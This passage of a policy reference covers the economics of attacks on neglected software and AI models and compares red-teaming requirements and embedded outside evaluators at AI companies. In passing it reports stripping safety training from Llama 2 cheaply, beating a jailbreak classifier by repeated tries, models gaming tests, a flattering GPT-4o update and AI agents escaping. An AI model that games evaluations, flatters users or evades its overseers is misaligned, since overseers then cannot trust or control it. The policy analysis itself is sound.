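Suppose an exploit reaches a million machines, each earns the attacker 10 cents a month, and the attacker discounts future income by 2% a month. If owners patch at a rate of 38% a month, the exploit is worth 100,000/(0.38 + 0.02), or about $250,000. If nobody ever patches, it is worth 100,000/0.02, or $5 million. So 50,000 abandoned machines are worth as much to this attacker as a million that owners patch slowly. O'Donnell's calculation doesn't account for the way neglect can make up for a small market share.

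Allodi and colleagues tested their ideas on Symantec data from more than a million computers. They checked how often the second of two attacks on similar machines used the same flaw as the first. When the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% still did. Attackers also rarely used a second flaw in the same software version. The one clear exception was Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was mostly a rearranged copy of the first and so took almost no effort to make. The pattern was unclear for server software.

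This evidence has limits. Allodi and colleagues collected the data in 2013, and their main statistical model explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines attackers hit. A shortage of skilled exploit writers could also produce a similar pattern. The study left out spies and other attackers who pick a few valuable targets.

Newer figures from Verizon support the same conclusion, though. Of 991 catalogued flaws with recorded attacks in a recent 12-month period, nearly half were attacked almost every day, and 80% of those dated from before 2024. Attackers do stop using other old flaws, and the longer they have left one alone, the less likely they are to return to it. After about a year, the chance is the same as if they had never used it.

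### When neglect becomes dangerous

Three conditions decide most of these cases. The attacker has to gain enough from each success (value). Enough targets have to be easy to find and stay vulnerable (scale). And the tools and skills for the new target can't cost too much (the cost of switching).

| Target | Value of each success | Scale | Cost of switching | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macs before 2012 | Ordinary | Small | High | Little recorded malware |
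| Macs with old Java, 2012 | Ordinary | Small | Low | More than 650,000 infections |
| Uncertified Android boxes | Very low | Millions | Low | A large botnet |
| Unsupported edge devices | High | Tens of thousands or more, easy to find | Low | State-backed attacks |
| Accounts that a dog's name opens | Modest | Thinly spread, costly to find | Low | Few attacks |

AI is lowering the cost for attackers of switching to new targets. In *Failure got cheap*, Vauda summarises a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues that values an exploit at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. At $10 a victim, an exploit that costs $100,000 needs 10,000 victims to break even. If an AI model cuts the cost to $1,000, it needs only 100, and thousands of obscure programs become worth attacking. Obscurity has protected many small platforms, which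 may now have to pay for security they didn't need before.

Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware activity in Verizon's data involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that the data predate the latest models, so the figure is probably already out of date.

### Older models, open weights and other companies' apps

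An older AI model that stays on sale is like an old phone in that its maker is busy with the new one. An API customer can switch to the older model by changing its name in a line of code. At least two of the users in Anthropic's misuse report did something like this: the bird flu researcher who worked with weaker Claude models and the Chinese developer that fell back on Opus 4.6. Attackers have less reason to switch because older models are usually less capable. That limits someone who needs expert biology, but it does very little to stop someone who needs a thousand friendly messages to lonely people.

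Open-weight models are the closest match to unsupported devices, because a developer can't recall a copy that someone has downloaded. The clearest example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in October 2022. The next version came out a month later and was trained on more strictly filtered data, but many users disliked the results and kept the old one. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found suspected images of child sexual abuse in the dataset used to train version 1.5 and recommended withdrawing models built on that version. Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from the main download site in August 2024, but other people's copies stayed online. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, had already found offenders using openly available image models on their own computers, where no company could see them.

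All three conditions hold here: the old model was good enough for the purpose, copies were widely available, and switching cost nothing. Safeguards inside an open-weight text model don't change this much. In 2023, Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. So only red-teaming done before release can fully protect the public from an open-weight model.

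Companies that build apps on another company's model are in roughly the same position as phone makers that use Android, and they can miss fixes such as the self-harm warning that Anthropic added to claude.ai. There is little public evidence that attackers look for badly maintained apps, so the comparison gives more reason to worry about slow fixes than about targeted attacks.

### Where the comparison with devices fails

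A company can repair a model it hosts without waiting for its customers, as Anthropic did with a new classifier after the jailbreak that led to export controls on Fable 5. A hosted model also stops running when the company retires it, whereas a router keeps working for years after its support ends. Leaving a hosted model weak is therefore usually the company's own choice, and the company has less excuse than a phone maker waiting for a chip maker.

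A good patch closes a software flaw completely, but a central repair to an AI system may not. Anthropic's classifier blocked that jailbreak technique in "over 99%" of cases. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company bans the account first. A bad central repair also reaches every user, as biologists found when Fable 5 wouldn't answer their questions.

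Outsiders can't yet properly compare how quickly software flaws and jailbreaks are fixed. CISA's catalogue records when it listed each exploited software flaw, and scanners show how long organisations take to fix it. Jailbreaks have no comparable public record, so nobody outside the AI companies can calculate a median time to repair.

The attacker economics also don't apply to harm that involves no attacker. Small market share protected Mac users because criminals had more profitable targets, but it doesn't protect a Swahili speaker who gets dangerous medical advice or a distressed teenager using an obscure app built on an old model.

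## Laws and public commitments that name the risks to test

A government can tell companies which harms to look for, including those that involve no attacker. The main American and European lists concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, which the largest developers were already testing for. The lists therefore put more pressure on careless companies than on careful ones with gaps in their testing.

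### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. In the first commitment, they agreed to have their own staff and independent experts red-team major new models, with "significant attention" to five subjects:

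- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- tool use, including control of physical systems
- models' ability to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The list doesn't mention fraud, self-harm or languages, though "societal risks" could cover almost anything. The commitments also left out many cheaper models. The September version applied only to models more powerful than a company's best existing model.

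Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Three were about red-teaming: whether a company tested its own models, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered every named risk. Two researchers scored each company separately, using only what it had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

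| Red-teaming score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 2 out of 3 | Google, Meta, Nvidia |
| 1 out of 3 | Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 0 out of 3 | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce |

The average was 35%, compared with 53% across all 30 questions. Seven companies showed that they did internal red-teaming and eight showed that they used outside red-teamers, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every named risk.

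These scores measure disclosure as much as testing. Microsoft got one point out of three, although its red team had attacked more than 100 products by then. The team published its account in January 2025, just too late to be counted. With yes-or-no scoring, a company also gets the same score for a weekend of testing as for a year of it. The commitments didn't specify how much testing was enough, and such vague wording helps explain why the two scorers initially disagreed on nearly a quarter of their answers.

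A smaller problem is that the study gives Palantir two different scores for protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model): 0% in the text and 100% in a table. This discrepancy alone moves the average for weight security from 17% to 23%. The red-teaming scores don't have this inconsistency.

A company could get full marks without testing for every important risk. OpenAI scored 100% on red-teaming, based on evidence up to December 2024. Four months later, it launched the over-flattering GPT-4o update without a launch test for sycophancy, a risk that wasn't on the list.

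Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments set specific goals, define what counts as meeting them and let the public check whether companies have met them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

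### What Europe and California require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do adversarial testing and assess "systemic" risks. In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they are complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

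California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers catastrophic risks. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | White House, 2023 | EU Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
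| Loss of control | Self-replication only | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Yes | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Part of a wider search | No |
| Outside testing | Promised for major releases | Required, with exceptions | Not required, but companies must disclose it |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | Regulators have had power to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

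The European Code requires companies to look beyond its four named risks for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include harm to public mental health and sexual images made without consent. A company that followed the Code carefully would at least have to consider many of the harms described earlier, though it could then decide that they weren't systemic.

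The Code also requires companies to have independent outsiders test a model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed or the company can't find qualified testers after an early search. The second exception could matter a lot, because few people can do this work well. A company that breaks the underlying law faces fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

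In California, a large AI company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also disclose how much it used outside testers, though it doesn't have to hire any. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies this size.

The Californian law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The dating apps described earlier, whose fake profiles Claude ran, reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and 25,000 people would have had to lose more than $40,000 each on average to reach the damage threshold. A single teenager's death would fall below the threshold for deaths and injuries. The activist who stole political records with Claude's help chose the targets personally,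 so the law probably wouldn't have counted that campaign as a cyberattack conducted without human oversight, however much damage it did.

### From a rule to a test at Anthropic

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the Californian law took effect. The framework describes how the company assesses the risks of cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and it sorts models into tiers by capability. California requires companies to follow their published frameworks, so Anthropic must apply these tiers unless it changes them. It has to publish and explain any important change within 30 days.

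California's law also affects what the public learns about outside testing. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it ran most of its evaluations itself, with some help from outsiders, which is the kind of information the state asks for.

The European list may have had a more direct effect on testing. Unlike the other two lists, the Code names harmful manipulation, and Anthropic's influence-campaign test of Mythos 5.1 addresses that risk. Anthropic might have built the test anyway, since covert influence was one of the most common kinds of misuse it reported. Either way, the Code directs effort towards something attackers do. The test was inconclusive, and the Code's general requirement for outside testing is most useful in such cases because an independent team could try a stronger test.

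### Harms that fall under other laws

California regulates companion chatbots separately. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain and publish a protocol for responding to users with suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is an AI and suggest taking a break. People harmed by violations can sue, which raises the company's share of the loss in the allocation model.

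The law doesn't require red-teaming. OpenAI's safeguards weakened in long conversations, but a company could publish a sensible protocol without testing whether it still works after two hours. The European investigation of Grok is based on another law.

Sometimes the law makes testing harder. In Britain, making an image of child sexual abuse is a crime, so a tester who checked whether a model would produce one risked prosecution. In November 2025, the government proposed letting authorised organisations carry out such tests.

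Security researchers face a similar problem in the United States. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten state frontier AI bills legally protected people who use AI to look for security flaws. A Michigan bill lists four critical risks, including a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". A developer that fears being blamed for any assistance with an attack has a reason to block security researchers as well as criminals.

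### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model could not have caught failures such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Whether outsiders can find such failures depends heavily on what each company lets them see and publish.

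Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would have employee-like access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reported that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their reports. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of its models' designs. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

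A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

| Assessor and host | What it examines | Main limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in preset categories |
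| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions of confidential information; employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor its models | Redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Redactions of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |
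| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, using the models' internal activity | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

Outside evaluators' freedom varies even within OpenAI. METR can set its own priorities, but only for the training run it and OpenAI have agreed on. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff who take part in the six-week project and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's staff can't hide an embarrassing result from the committee.

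Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they can freely have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

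In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme gives them less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

METR's first reports from Anthropic suggest that deep access is valuable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

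On the same day, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much wider scope than the preset categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and explain that the redactions mattered, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

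A company may also choose not to use its power over a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, even though the review called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

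### Who pays, and what the evaluators leave out

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing, equipment and a place to work. METR has traditionally relied on donations and refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations. These arrangements avoid the problem Anderson saw in laboratories that depended on the vendors they were certifying, but donations may not cover evaluations of every developer and every new model.

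Anthropic is trying another approach with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation, including red-teaming, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This is a very large sum for the field. But Accenture has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe, because it helps businesses use AI and in 2025 set up a joint group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

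OpenAI's first embedded assessments all cover how models behave and are monitored during training and internal use. They don't cover fraud, low-resource languages or distressed users, although Transluce studies child safety in its other work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 proposal from the AI policy research group GovAI, also recommends starting with internal subjects, namely the monitoring of AI agents, their security permissions and the alignment of models. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. These priorities are sensible after AI agents escaped over the summer, but they leave most harms to people outside the companies for others to test.

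### Publicly funded red-teaming

A public body could consider everyone's losses when choosing tests, and so spend much more time on harms to third parties. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* proposes exercises in which governments recruit members of the public to attack systems supplied by companies. These exercises could particularly help small app developers that can't afford a red team.

In autumn 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise with 457 participants, open to adults living in the United States. Participants attacked three language models in three fictional products, trying to get harmful advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The harmful advice and factual errors could hurt or mislead people even without a malicious user. Testing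 for spoilers is an easy way to check whether a product follows its instructions, but it is a strange use of scarce testers.

Thirty of the highest scorers were eligible for an in-person exercise at a security conference that October. Two teams attacked AI products from four developers, using six risk categories from a NIST guide, and judged whether the guide was useful to red-teamers. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the teams had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, including by leaking personal data and producing misinformation. It also reported that some of the guide's categories were too vague to be useful. The government never published the report on the exercise. Participants attributed this partly to the coming change of administration.

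The exercise therefore produced useful findings, but the public funding didn't ensure that the public heard about them. The exercise also tested only systems whose owners had applied. A developer that expects bad results can choose not to apply, so a public programme would work much better if the government could choose which products to test.

Governments also have their own priorities. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and moved its focus away from bias and free speech. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name and now concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. Public money can pay for tests that companies have no reason to run, but someone has to keep that money from being moved to whichever threat worries ministers most. Singapore's multilingual exercise is one example of a government choosing to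 test a neglected subject.

### What happens to the risks that nobody names

Naming the risks that every developer must test for makes companies easier to compare, because outsiders can at least see who skipped a test. Comparing the results is harder, and requires developers to use common methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could verify, and that models may have learned to game the tests.

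The argument for naming catastrophes is stronger because, as the pandemic example showed, liability alone gives companies too little reason to test for the worst disasters. A legal duty to test can correct that.

A law that names one risk may draw testing away from others. Suppose the invented company from the start of this reference has 100 hours to divide among three surfaces: its office assistant, a named risk and an unnamed one. Each would cause $10 million of harm without testing, and each hour spent on a surface still removes 2% of its remaining harm. The company bears 80% of the harm from the assistant and 20% of the harm from each of the other two. A new law then raises the company's share of the named harm to 80%.

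| Surface | Hours before the law | Harm left | Hours after the law | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 80 | $2.04 million | 50 | $3.68 million |
| Named risk | 10 | $8.15 million | 50 | $3.68 million |
| Unnamed risk | 10 | $8.15 million | 0 | $10.00 million |
| Total | 100 | $18.34 million | 100 | $17.36 million |

The law reduces total harm by about $1 million, but people exposed to the unnamed risk are worse off because the company stops testing for it. An even split would have left about $15.4 million of harm.

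If the company hires more testers instead of moving the ones it has, adding about 69 hours for the named risk, the unnamed risk keeps its 10 hours and total harm falls to about $12.2 million. The effect of naming a risk therefore depends heavily on whether the testing budget grows. It probably has to grow when the named risk requires virologists or other specialists, because a company can't turn its self-harm testers into biologists. A company can much more easily reassign engineers who build simulated users or automated attackers, or shift a manager's attention in the last week before a launch.

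A regulator could check for this by asking each company for its total testing budget before and after a rule takes effect. The European requirement to search for unlisted risks should also help, if regulators ask companies to explain what they ruled out. Otherwise a company can meet that requirement by writing a paragraph and assign its testers to the named risks.
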